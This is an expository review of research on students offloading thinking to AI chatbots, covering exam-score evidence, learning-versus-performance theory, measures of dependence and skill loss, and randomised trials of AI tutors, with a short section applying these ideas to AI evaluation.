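# Cognitive offloading to AI in education, and what it teaches about detecting reliance on AI in evaluations

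## Cognitive offloading, learning and what a test score is meant to show

Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside the head, such as a written note, a calculator or an AI system, to reduce the mental work a task requires. Chatbots such as ChatGPT now let students offload nearly all of an assignment, including the reasoning the teacher wanted them to practise. Education researchers study whether students who work this way still learn, and whether their marks still reflect what they know. Similarly, people who evaluate AI systems need to work out how much of a result a person or a model could have produced without outside help.

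In spring 2026 the economist Roberto Serrano let an advanced undergraduate class at Brown University take its midterm exam at home, because a fatal shooting had left some students afraid to come to campus. The rules allowed no books or notes, and Serrano trusted the students to follow them. The final was proctored, meaning that students took it under supervision that restricted outside help. Topaz and Bahl (2026) analysed the published scores of the 59 students who completed the course in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*. The average fell from 95.7 out of 100 on the midterm to 48.8 on the final. Three students went from 100 to 0, according to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*.

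For each of those three students, we can't tell from the marks alone whether the midterm measured ChatGPT and the final measured the student. Some evidence suggests that they did. Gioino (2026), in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*, reported that dozens of midterm papers contained the same convoluted argument for a result that has a much simpler proof, and that ChatGPT produced that argument too when the graders gave it the question. But nobody has shown that any of these three students used AI, and a zero can have other causes, such as panic. Topaz and Bahl conclude that the class's scores are compatible with unauthorised AI use and also with a final that tested substantially different knowledge and skills.

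### What counts as offloading

The usual definition comes from *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), a review by the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert. The review describes offloading as physical action that reduces mental demand by changing how much information a task requires a person to process. Its everyday examples are tilting your head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone to remind you of an appointment. This definition is a little wider than the one above, because no outside object does any of the work when you tilt your head. The reminder is closer to the AI case because the phone keeps track of the appointment for you.

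A reminder only stores information, and a calculator only carries out a procedure its user has already chosen, but a chatbot can also choose the procedure. In *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*, Lodge and Loble (2026) write that students can now offload analysis, synthesis and creation, and they distinguish beneficial offloading from detrimental offloading. Their distinction rests on cognitive load theory, an account of teaching based on the limited amount of information the mind can hold and work on at once. Some of the load on a learner is extraneous and comes from confusing instructions or side tasks. The rest is intrinsic and comes from the difficulty of the material itself. A student who has an AI check her grammar while she works out an argument reduces her extraneous load and can give the argument more attention. A student who asks for the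 whole essay hands over the intrinsic load, which Lodge and Loble call outsourcing.

Which work is intrinsic to a lesson depends on what the student is supposed to learn, so nobody can sort uses of AI into good and bad without knowing that first. In a course on English grammar, checking the grammar is intrinsic. A calculator does no harm to a physics student who learned long division years ago, but it defeats the purpose for a child who is learning long division this week.

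### Performance and learning

How well someone does during practice is a poor guide to how much they are learning, even when they have no aid. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments on this point. It uses "performance" for what can be measured during practice or immediately after it, which may be temporary. "Learning" is the relatively permanent change that supports retention (doing the task after a delay) and transfer (using the skill in conditions different from practice).

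Learning can occur without a change in performance, and the reverse can also happen. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and the third found food only from day 11 onwards. Until then, the third group made as many errors as the rats that never got food. After the food appeared, its errors dropped almost immediately to about the level of the group that had always been fed. The third group had been learning the maze during the first ten days, but this hadn't shown in its performance.

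The opposite pattern is more worrying for a teacher. Soderstrom and Bjork describe an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor in which people learned to calculate the volumes of four differently shaped objects. One group did four problems on each shape before moving on to the next, while the other did the problems in a mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the second solved more a week later. Shea and Morgan found a similar reversal with physical skills. Their participants learned three sequences of arm movements for knocking over small wooden barriers, and practised each sequence 18 times. Those who finished one sequence before starting the next were faster during practice, but those who practised in random order were faster overall on tests ten minutes and ten days later. The random-order group also did better on a sequence that nobody had practised. Psychologists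 use the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles like these, which slow practice down but make learning last.

A teacher who graded those participants on their practice sessions would have picked the worse training method both times, even though the practice scores reflected only the participants' own work. When a student practises with AI, the score reflects the work of the student and the software together. This is the assisted score, and the unassisted score is the score on comparable tasks without the aid. A quiz without AI at the end of the same lesson removes the aid, but by Soderstrom and Bjork's definitions it still measures performance. To measure learning, the teacher has to remove the AI and wait before testing, and preferably include some problems that look unlike the practised ones.

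### Construct and validity

Test designers use the word "construct" for the ability or knowledge they want a test to measure. For Serrano's midterm, the construct was something like the ability to reason about welfare economics and prove results in it. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so an examiner scores a student's answers and infers the ability from the score.

Validity is how well the evidence supports that conclusion, so a score can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. Suppose the student with the 100 and the 0 did use ChatGPT on the midterm. The 100 is decent evidence that this student can hand in correct answers when given ChatGPT and most of a day, but very weak evidence that the student understands welfare economics, which is what anyone who reads the transcript will assume.

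Construct-irrelevant variance is the variation in students' scores that comes from anything other than the construct. A mathematics test with wordy questions produces some, because slow readers lose marks for their reading. Access to AI produces a great deal on an unsupervised test, where two students who understand the material equally well may score 70 and 100 because one of them asked a chatbot. Supervision removes that source of error but can add another, since some people freeze in exam halls. A test may also cover too little of its construct. A three-hour exam, for example, can't show whether a student can stay with a hard problem for a week. The lower, supervised mark is usually the better evidence of what a student can do alone, but for both these reasons it is not automatically the true one.

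If two tests measure the same thing, students who score well on one should tend to score well on the other. Correlation measures the strength of that tendency, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Topaz and Bahl calculated a correlation of 0.06 between the midterm and final marks of the 59 students at Brown. They also simulated classes in which nobody had help and marks fell for innocent reasons, such as anxiety or a harder final, and the correlation in those classes was roughly 0.4 to 0.7. A harder final lowers most marks by similar amounts, so stronger students stay ahead of weaker ones. The two exams at Brown may still be weakly linked, but a student's midterm mark was almost useless for predicting their final mark.

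Based on his own reading of the evidence, Serrano has given up take-home exams and will no longer count weekly homework towards his students' grades, Gioino reports. Homework may still be good practice, but Serrano no longer accepts a homework mark as valid evidence of what a student can do.

### Use, reliance, dependence and skill loss

Arguments about students and AI often treat four different things as one.

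*Use* means only that someone turned to the aid. It differs from access, since many people who have access to a tool don't use it.

*Reliance* is how much of the work a person hands to the aid. Two students can use AI equally often and rely on it to very different degrees. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, studied a university course on mathematical proof whose AI system included an open chatbot, which students could ask for the next step of a proof, and a feedback tool, which commented only after a student had submitted a written attempt. A student could get ten proof steps from ten visits to the chatbot, but would have to submit ten written attempts to use the feedback tool as often. A log of visits or messages therefore measures use, and a researcher who wants to treat it as a measure of reliance has to justify doing so.

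*Dependence* is how far the score falls when the aid is taken away. An accountant who does every sum on a calculator relies on it heavily, but she depends on it very little for accuracy if she would get the same answers on paper, only more slowly.

*Skill loss* means that a person's unassisted ability is lower than it would have been if they had not used the aid. It includes both skills that decayed and skills that never formed.

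An invented example shows how the last two differ. A student working alone scores 50 on a test. She then practises with AI for a month, scoring 90 on the practice work, and scores 55 when tested alone again. A comparable student also starts at 50, practises for the same month without AI and reaches 65.

| | Alone, before practice | During practice | Alone, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student who practised with AI | 50 | 90, with AI | 55 |
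| Student who practised without AI | 50 | no AI | 65 |

If the first student would still score 90 with AI after the month, her dependence is 90 − 55 = 35 points. Her skill loss is 65 − 55 = 10 points. Her unassisted score rose by 5 points, so a teacher who compared only her two unassisted scores would consider the month a modest success. A teacher who saw only her practice work would think she had nearly mastered the subject.

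Most of her 35-point dependence has nothing to do with how she practised. If the second student would also score 90 with AI, his dependence is 90 − 65 = 25, even though he practised without it. Only the remaining 10 points of her dependence are skill loss. Dependence and skill loss can move in opposite directions. If the AI could have raised her score to 90 on the first day, her dependence then would have been 40, so over the month it fell by 5 points while her skill loss grew from 0 to 10. Dependence also changes with the tool, so a better model that raised her assisted score to 98 would increase her dependence to 43 without any change in her skill.

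Dependence is the easier of the two to measure, because it only requires giving the same person two comparable tests, one with the aid and one without. Measuring skill loss requires estimating how the student would have done if she had practised alone. Comparing her with one classmate who did is unreliable, since he may be quicker or may have had a good day. Researchers get a better estimate when they randomly assign many students to practise with or without AI and compare the group averages. Practising with AI doesn't always reduce skill. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students with access to AI while they studied scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a later test than students without it, and were still ahead a week afterwards.

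Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, draws much the same distinctions in symbols. *Z* is the kind of help the system is set up to give, and *A* is the division of mental work that results. *Y* is the immediate output, while *K*₀ and *K*₁ are unassisted ability before and after a period of use. In the example, the first student has a *Y* of 90, a *K*₀ of 50 and a *K*₁ of 55. Her gain, *K*₁ − *K*₀, is 5 and the second student's is 15, so the skill loss is 10. Fan keeps *Z* and *A* apart because the design of a tool does not determine how people use it. A student can click through hints without thinking, or take a finished answer and check every line. Fan also treats *A* as a profile over several kinds of work, including planning, producing, checking and correcting. Reliance is hard to put into a single number because a student may let the AI plan a proof and then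 write every step herself.

The terms "appropriate reliance" and "overreliance" can also cause confusion. Both come up in research on how people take advice from AI. Chen and colleagues, citing earlier work, define appropriate reliance as following the advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following the advice when it is wrong. Both terms concern the quality of the user's immediate decision. A student who copies only correct steps from a chatbot relies on it appropriately in this sense, but may still be unable to write a proof the next day.

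### The same problem in AI evaluation

Evaluators of AI face this problem both with people who use AI and with the models themselves. AI companies hold large records of assisted work. The Anthropic Economic Index, published by the maker of the chatbot Claude, draws on more than four million conversations. Fan points out that such records cover tasks, styles of interaction and outputs, but not what the users could do on their own. In terms of the example, they show the assisted 90s but not whether each user would have scored 55 or 85 alone. An evaluator needs those unassisted scores to tell whether an assistant lets people do something they otherwise couldn't, such as write software or do something dangerous. When a model is being tested, it takes the place of the student, and the aid may be a search engine, another program or a leaked copy of the answers. A model that finds a solution on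 a web page earns the same mark as one that works it out. Whether that spoils the result depends on the construct. Searching is part of the skill if the evaluator wants to measure online research, but if the evaluator wants to measure reasoning, a lookup adds construct-irrelevant variance, just as a chatbot does in a take-home exam.

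## Why people offload and what they miss when they do

When deciding whether to ask a chatbot about a hard fraction problem, a student guesses whether she could solve it herself and how much effort that would take. Psychologists call this kind of thinking about one's own thinking metacognition. It includes monitoring, such as noticing that you don't understand something, and control, such as deciding to look it up. According to the metacognitive account of offloading, people decide whether to use an aid partly by monitoring their own ability, so a student who misjudges her ability will also misjudge when she needs help.

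### Choosing to offload

People with poorer memories offload more, and so do people who merely believe their memories are poor. *Offloading items from memory* describes work by Sam Gilbert in which both patterns held even though people's confidence was unrelated to how well they remembered. A capable student who doubts herself may therefore hand over work she could have done. *Get the unbalance right*, which summarises research on reminders, reports that people also offload more when a task is demanding. They tend to set more reminders than they need, and people who were previously allowed to offload keep doing so more than people who weren't.

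People also offload less when the aid takes longer to use. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, had 172 students copy arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet. The screen never showed the original and the copy together, so students could memorise several pictures at once or keep going back to look. The study counted going back more often as more offloading. Half the students had to wait two seconds for the original to open. They opened it 2.3 times per arrangement on average, compared with 3.6 times for the others, and placed more pictures correctly after their first look (7.2 compared with 5.5).

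Offloading saved time. The students who could look back without waiting finished each arrangement in 49 seconds, while the other group took 55, not counting the enforced waits. Both groups made very few errors. The experiment didn't test time pressure directly, but a student with an essay due tonight has a reason to choose the faster method, since any benefit from doing the work herself will come later.

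### The step that offloading removes

People can accept wrong answers from an AI, but correct answers can also hurt their learning, because they no longer have to produce the answers themselves. Recalling something, which psychologists call retrieval practice, makes it easier to recall later, often more so than studying it again. In the experiments in *Reversing the testing effect by feedback is a matter of performance criterion*, people practised some word pairs by trying to recall them and others by rereading them. A week later, they had better memory for the pairs they had tried to recall.

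That advantage lasted longer when people recalled more during practice. In the first experiment, people saw the pairs once beforehand and recalled fewer than 30% of them during practice. After the week's delay, one round of feedback put the reread pairs ahead. In the second experiment, people saw the pairs three times beforehand and recalled 66% to 73% during practice, and the reread pairs never overtook the others in five rounds of testing.

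A related finding, the generation effect, is that people remember material they have produced themselves better than material they have only read. A student who works out that 3/8 divided by 5/8 is 3/5 should remember it better than one who reads the solution in a chat window, even if the second student follows every line.

Retrieval and generation are desirable difficulties, like the mixed practice that Soderstrom and Bjork describe. A difficulty is desirable only if it makes the learner do the mental work she needs to practise and she can manage at least some of it. Confusing instructions make a lesson harder but meet neither condition. The word-pair results suggest that practice is weak when the learner mostly fails, so a student who can't start a problem may learn more with a hint than without one.

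Skipping recall once does little harm, but the harm could accumulate if skipping becomes a habit. In a 2018 article from UC Santa Cruz, the psychologist Benjamin Storm argues that people who are used to Google retrieve information from their own memory less often, and so lose chances to organise what they know.

### What people remember after offloading

After the copying task, Grinschgl and colleagues gave the students a surprise memory test. The students had to rebuild each arrangement from memory, choosing from the 12 original pictures and 12 new ones. Those who had faced the two-second delay put 7.1 pictures in the right place on average, and the others 5.9. The researchers' statistical analysis suggested that most of the difference came from looking back less often. That isn't certain, because students with better memories may both look back less and remember more, and the students who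 faced the delay may have used the waits to rehearse.

A third experiment, with 172 new students, gives stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the offloading. Half the students could look back as often as they liked, while the rest could place only one picture after each look. The researchers also warned half of each group that a memory test was coming. The table gives the average number of pictures, out of 12, that students later put in the right place.

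| | No warning of the test | Warned of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose how often to look back | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Had to look back for every picture | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Students who had to offload as much as possible remembered very little without a warning, but nearly caught up when they were given one. The warned students also took about ten seconds longer over each arrangement than unwarned students under the same rule, which suggests that they were spending time memorising. People could still learn the pictures while offloading if they had a reason to. It's less clear how far this applies to a skill such as writing proofs, where studying a finished answer is a poor substitute for producing one.

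Warning people about a test may not change how much they offload. In the second experiment, students who knew about the test looked back less and remembered more, but in the third, students who could choose looked back about as often with a warning as without one.

A student who saves her notes to a file can expect to find them again. In four experiments published in *Science* in 2011, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner found that people recalled fewer facts when they believed a computer had saved them than when they believed it had erased them. People were better at recalling where to find the saved information. Journalists and researchers often call this the "Google effect".

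The replication record is mixed, partly because the four experiments tested different claims. The first, with 46 participants, tested whether hard trivia questions make people think of the internet. After hard questions, participants took longer to name the colour of computer-related words such as "Google", as if the words' meaning were distracting them. Camerer and colleagues found no significant effect in a 2018 replication with 234 people. Sparrow objected that they had repeated words, used outdated computer terms and changed a number-memory task done alongside the colour naming. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, addressed those objections and still didn't find the effect. After hard questions, the 89 people in his sample took 821 milliseconds on internet words and 825 on other words. The data were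 about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

The claim about saved and erased information has held up better. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, replicated the effect in two experiments, but only when a practice phase had shown participants that saving worked reliably. People who had seen it fail remembered saved information no worse than deleted information. This fits the metacognitive account, since people have little reason to rely on a file that may not be there.

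Saving one thing can also help a person learn the next. In *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, a manuscript of work they published in 2015, Stone and Storm had 20 students study two lists of ten nouns in each of six rounds. In half the rounds, the students saved the first list before studying the second, knowing they could restudy the first before being tested on it. They recalled 43% of the second list when they had saved the first, and 33% when they hadn't. This experiment was small, but a second one with 48 students confirmed the result, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*. The benefit disappeared when students thought the file might not save properly. In a third experiment, it also disappeared when the first list was short, presumably because a short list left little to offload.

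Offloading doesn't always bring this benefit. *Digital amnesia* (Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman, 2026) reports seven experiments with 892 students. Taking screenshots of artworks worsened students' memory of the artworks and didn't consistently improve their memory for later pictures or their performance on a later task. Most of these students weren't trying to memorise anything, whereas Stone and Storm's students knew they would be tested on the second list. Perhaps offloading helps mainly when people already have another use for the attention it frees.

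### Mistaking outside knowledge for one's own

People who have just looked up an explanation may also overestimate how much they know. Fisher, who calls this an illusion, published nine experiments on it with Goddu and Keil in 2015. People who had searched the internet for explanations later rated their own knowledge higher than people who had not, even on topics unrelated to their searches, as Pacific Standard reported in *Searching the Internet Creates an Illusion of Knowledge*. Their searches could hardly have taught them much about those topics. The difference remained when the researchers matched the content and the time spent on it.

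People may have been rating what they could explain with access to the internet, so Fisher and his colleagues also asked them how active their brains would be while they answered. Those who had searched expected more activity. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the basic result in four experiments, in which participants rated their ability to explain something higher if they had searched for the explanation than if they had only read the same text.

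How easy an aid feels to use is a poor guide to how useful it is. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 workers wrote two short documents with AI. For the first document, about half had to state their goals and break the task into parts before the AI drafted anything. This group wrote better documents and showed some signs of remembering the topics better three days later. But they rated the AI as less helpful and the work as more demanding, so a worker who chose the tool that felt more helpful might well have picked the worse one.

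### Asking for help and asking for the answer

A learner can use an AI without handing over the whole problem. Help-seeking researchers distinguish instrumental help, which is just enough for her to keep solving the problem herself, from executive help, which is having someone else solve it. Asking how to divide one fraction by another is instrumental, and asking for the result is executive.

The same person may ask for both kinds of help within a few minutes. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who asked an AI how to work out a fraction problem, gave two wrong answers and then asked for the solution. A request for a hint can also be executive in practice. In older tutoring programs, learners who kept clicking for hints until the answer appeared tended to learn less.

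Maier and colleagues tested whether people would ask an AI for fewer complete answers if they could see how they were using it. They analysed results from 704 adults in the UK, who practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. One group practised alone, and the other four had an assistant that gave a complete answer only on explicit request. After each practice problem, participants in two of those four groups received feedback on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, along with something to notice on the next problems. The feedback didn't tell them how much help to request.

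The feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for the complete answer to a given problem. Its clearest effect was to make people less likely to offload twice in a row. After offloading one problem, participants offloaded the next in 69.7% of cases without feedback and 55.9% with it. Those who received feedback also scored about five percentage points higher on the test, or roughly a third of a question. That gain passed the one-sided significance test the researchers had planned in advance, but it is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to almost 11 points.

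The researchers also tried giving fewer points for correct answers reached with more help. In two of the four groups with AI, a correct answer earned 10 points if the participant had asked for no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full solution. These participants used the assistant less, but their requests for full solutions did not clearly drop and their test scores did not improve. The points had no cash value, so a stronger incentive might work better.

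Feedback didn't significantly improve people's predictions of their test scores, or how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. Participants in every group, including those with no feedback, scored an average of 0.5 to 0.9 questions higher than they had predicted. These underestimates differ from the inflated ratings after internet searches, perhaps because these participants saw the correct solution after every practice problem and could tell how they were doing.

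Feedback also did not stop people from trying the assistant. About two thirds of participants used it at least once and just under 40% asked for at least one complete answer, both in the group whose only intervention was feedback and in the group with no intervention. An earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues found that people gave up sooner once the AI was gone, and 61% said they had used it mainly to get answers. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask explicitly may have discouraged some of their own participants.

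That may also be why access to AI did little measurable harm in their study. The group that practised alone scored 65% on the test, and the group with the assistant but no intervention scored 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. The group that received only feedback scored 67%, which is no clear advantage over practising without AI. Participants who asked for more complete answers did score lower, but they may have been worse at fractions to begin with. The test came straight after practice, so it didn't measure whether the feedback had a lasting effect on learning.

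## What learners can do when the AI is taken away

Maier and colleagues let people practise fractions with or without an AI, then tested everyone without it. Most of the stronger experiments on AI and learning use this approach, called a removal design.

### How the removal design works

Researchers randomly choose which learners may use the AI. With enough learners, the two groups will be similar on average in ability, motivation and everything else, so a later difference between them comes either from chance or from access to the AI. Both groups practise the same material. The researchers then take the AI away and give everyone the same test under the same conditions.

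The difference in practice scores is how much the AI adds to performance. If the group with access scores lower on the final test, the gap is an estimate of the average skill loss.

The lottery determines who has access to AI, but not who uses it. Results also depend on what the group without AI gets instead, which might be a textbook, a search engine or nothing, and on whether that group follows the rules. In a pilot for the programming experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About 25% still did after stricter warnings, so the researchers moved to a recruitment platform where they could check screen recordings. Such cheating makes the groups more alike, which can hide a real effect.

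To compare trials that used different tests, researchers divide the gap between groups' scores by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around their average. A gain of 0.2 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile, and a gain of 0.7 SD to about the 76th.

### Trials that found a loss

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes the best-known trial of taking AI away from learners. It involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty maths classes at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised it, and they then took an exam with books and laptops closed. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' grades.

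The classes differed only in what they could use during practice. Some had just their notes and textbook. Others also had either GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which ran on the same GPT-4 model but had instructions to give hints without the answer. The table shows the average scores out of 100 for classes without AI, then adds each tool's estimated effect to those averages.

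| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI, a gap of 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 SD. The margin of error runs from roughly 1 to 10 points, so the trial is better evidence that there was a loss than of how large it was.

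Bastani and colleagues found little sign that GPT Base's wrong answers had misled pupils on the exam. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", the message pupils sent most often, it answered only 51% of the practice problems correctly. Pupils with GPT Base did much worse in practice on the problems it tended to get wrong, but its error rate made no clear difference to their scores on the matching exam problems. The researchers concluded that pupils had mainly used it as a crutch. Pupils who had used GPT Base did not realise they had learned less than the others.

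People can also do worse after practising with an AI that gives correct answers. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments and gave the AI, GPT-5, the solution to every problem in advance. In the first experiment, people worked on 12 fraction problems with or without the AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had had access to the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

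Part of that gap came from a flaw in the analysis. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass this check by copying from the AI. This check and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short pretest before anyone had the AI, and the gap shrank to six points (71% compared with 77%). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points.

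These gaps may reflect effort as well as skill. Participants received a flat fee and faced no penalty for skipping problems. In each experiment, people who had lost the AI skipped more problems, and the difference in skipping was about half as large as the gap in problems solved. If they could have solved every problem they skipped, about half of that gap would come from being less willing to try. The Turkish pupils had more reason to try because the exam counted towards their grades.

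Shen and Tamkin's main experiment tested 52 professional and freelance programmers who had never used Trio, a software library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. On a quiz straight afterwards, the programmers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. News reports describe this result as "17% lower", the same figure as in the Turkish trial, but the gap was 17 percentage points for the programmers and 5.4 for the pupils.

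The programmers with AI weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent many minutes writing questions to it. The quiz gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice for those questions.

All of these tests came within minutes of practice. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) assigned 120 business undergraduates to study artificial intelligence with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group scored 57.5% and the other group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD.

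The ChatGPT group had also studied for less time, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. Access to ChatGPT may have caused this difference, in which case the trial still shows that offering it reduced what students remembered. But the trial can't show that an hour of study with ChatGPT teaches less than an hour without it. Judging from the published statistics, the final comparison included only about 85 of the 120 students. If different kinds of students dropped out of each group, the groups were no longer comparable.

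### Hints instead of answers

GPT Tutor prevented the loss in the Turkish trial, but pupils who had used it did no better on the exam than pupils who had used a textbook. The margin of error rules out a gain of more than about two points.

It's also unclear which of GPT Tutor's safeguards worked. It withheld answers, but its instructions also contained the correct solution to every problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes, so it was also more accurate than GPT Base.

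*Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (Li, Liu and Ye, 2026) compared two chatbots that differed only in their instructions. According to *The Answer Machine*, a review of the paper, the trial included 583 students in 12 analytics courses. Some students practised with a search engine, some with standard ChatGPT, and some with a version given about 200 words of instructions to break problems down, supply background knowledge and never give the final answer. Compared with the search engine, standard ChatGPT raised practice scores by 7.1 points but lowered scores on a paper exam by 4.2 points. The guided version raised exam scores by 9.2 points, and the benefit persisted in an assessment weeks later.

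Students who already knew more of the course material gained more from the guided version, perhaps because they were better able to act on its hints. Students rated the guided version more useful for learning but used the standard version 12.9% more.

A much larger trial found a smaller benefit. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, studied more than 6,000 middle-school students in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. Every student used the same maths software, with videos, immediate feedback and worked solutions, and half also had an AI tutor designed to avoid giving answers. The researchers separately randomised a mastery rule, which required students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, so a student who got one answer from the AI would still have to solve the next problem.

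The mastery rule alone made students practise more but didn't clearly improve their scores a week later. Among students under the rule, those with the AI tutor scored about three points higher on the first type of problem if they had practised it, and no higher if they hadn't. The three-point gain was only marginally significant, but it was about as large as the benefit of the practice itself. The tutor also had less to add because the students without AI already had good software to learn from.

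Learners can also benefit from AI help that they can't use to get answers on demand. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) tested maths help that ChatGPT had written in advance. In their study of 274 participants, people who received this help had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who received none.

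### Trials that found no loss

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, the economists Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes tested ordinary ChatGPT, without safeguards, and found a gain in learning. In supervised computer labs, 211 Middlebury College undergraduates learned about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing. They had up to 35 minutes to study the topic and write a roughly 500-word essay, with or without AI, and then took a short multiple-choice test without it. A week later they took another test and wrote a new essay, both without AI.

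Students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the immediate test, a gain of 0.27 SD, and 5.1 points higher a week later. The immediate gain ranges from 6.3 to 7.2 points across versions of the paper, and the March 2026 draft reports no fading over the week, so the evidence that the gain lasted is stronger than the evidence for how much of it lasted. Only 68% of the students with access used AI. If access helped only those who used it, their average immediate gain would be nearly 10 points.

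Some students with AI access also broke the rules on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain. Rule-breaking can't easily explain why students who had originally had AI later wrote unaided essays that graders rated higher for style and relevance.

Other trials found no clear effect. In a 2026 trial at the University of Nottingham, 572 students took a short Esperanto lesson and then practised for about 20 minutes with ordinary web browsing, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and written advice on using it to learn. In their review of the evidence, Contractor and Reyes calculate effects on the unaided exam of 0.04 SD for ChatGPT alone and −0.12 SD for ChatGPT with the advice. Neither group differed reliably from the students who only browsed, although the students with AI attempted fewer practice questions.

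Chen and colleagues studied a proof-writing course at Carnegie Mellon University in which 153 students were randomly assigned to receive a chatbot and a feedback tool after either the first or the second midterm exam. While only the early group had access, it scored 2.56 points higher on homework. The two groups' scores on the second midterm, which students took without AI, did not differ significantly. The course didn't forbid other AI tools, so the later group could use them for homework while it waited. The trial may therefore understate both the benefits and the harms of AI.

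The table compares the main results. A minus sign means that learners who had practised with AI did worse on the unaided test than those who had not.

| Trial | Learners and task | Time until test | Effect on unaided score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers, new software library | Minutes | −0.74 SD |
| Barcaui | 120 undergraduates, studying AI | 45 days | −0.68 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | 201 adults, reading | Minutes | −0.42 SD |
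| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 667 adults, fractions | Minutes | −0.20 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 pupils, maths | Same session | −0.2 SD with GPT Base, about 0 with GPT Tutor |
| Li, Liu and Ye, in *The Answer Machine* | 583 students, analytics | Exam after practice | −4.2 points with standard ChatGPT, +9.2 with guided version |
| Chen and colleagues | 153 undergraduates, proofs | Next midterm | No significant difference |
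| Nottingham trial, in Contractor and Reyes | 572 students, Esperanto | Same session | +0.04 SD, or −0.12 SD with advice |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Over 6,000 pupils, maths | One week | About +3 points with hints and mastery rule |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates, new topic and essay | Minutes and one week | +0.27 SD at once, still positive after a week |

The length of the delay doesn't explain the disagreement, since the two trials that tested ordinary ChatGPT after a week or more had opposite results. The two largest losses come from two of the smallest trials, so they may be overestimates.

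### Does it depend on who does the thinking?

The usual explanation for these conflicting results is that AI harms learning when it does the thinking and helps when the learner does. Comparisons within the trials mostly fit this explanation. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who said they used the AI mainly for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and people who used it for hints or clarification solved 76%. Four of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had the AI write all their code and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts and averaged 65%, close to the 67% average of the programmers without AI.

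Contractor and Reyes saw something similar in their students' chat logs. Students who mainly asked for explanations still had their test gains a week later. Those who had the AI draft text for them wrote slightly better essays at first, but that improvement disappeared when they no longer had the AI.

In all these comparisons, though, the learners chose how to use the AI, and people who ask for answers may differ from people who ask for hints in ways that affect their scores. In the fraction experiment, 37 of the people with access to the AI said they hadn't used it. They solved 89% of the final problems, while the people without access, who worked in nearly the same conditions, solved 77%. The AI is unlikely to have caused that 12-point gap. The 37 were probably more skilled or more determined from the start, even though the groups' scores on a three-question pretest hadn't differed significantly.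 Similar differences between people could also explain the 11-point gap between those who wanted hints and those who wanted answers.

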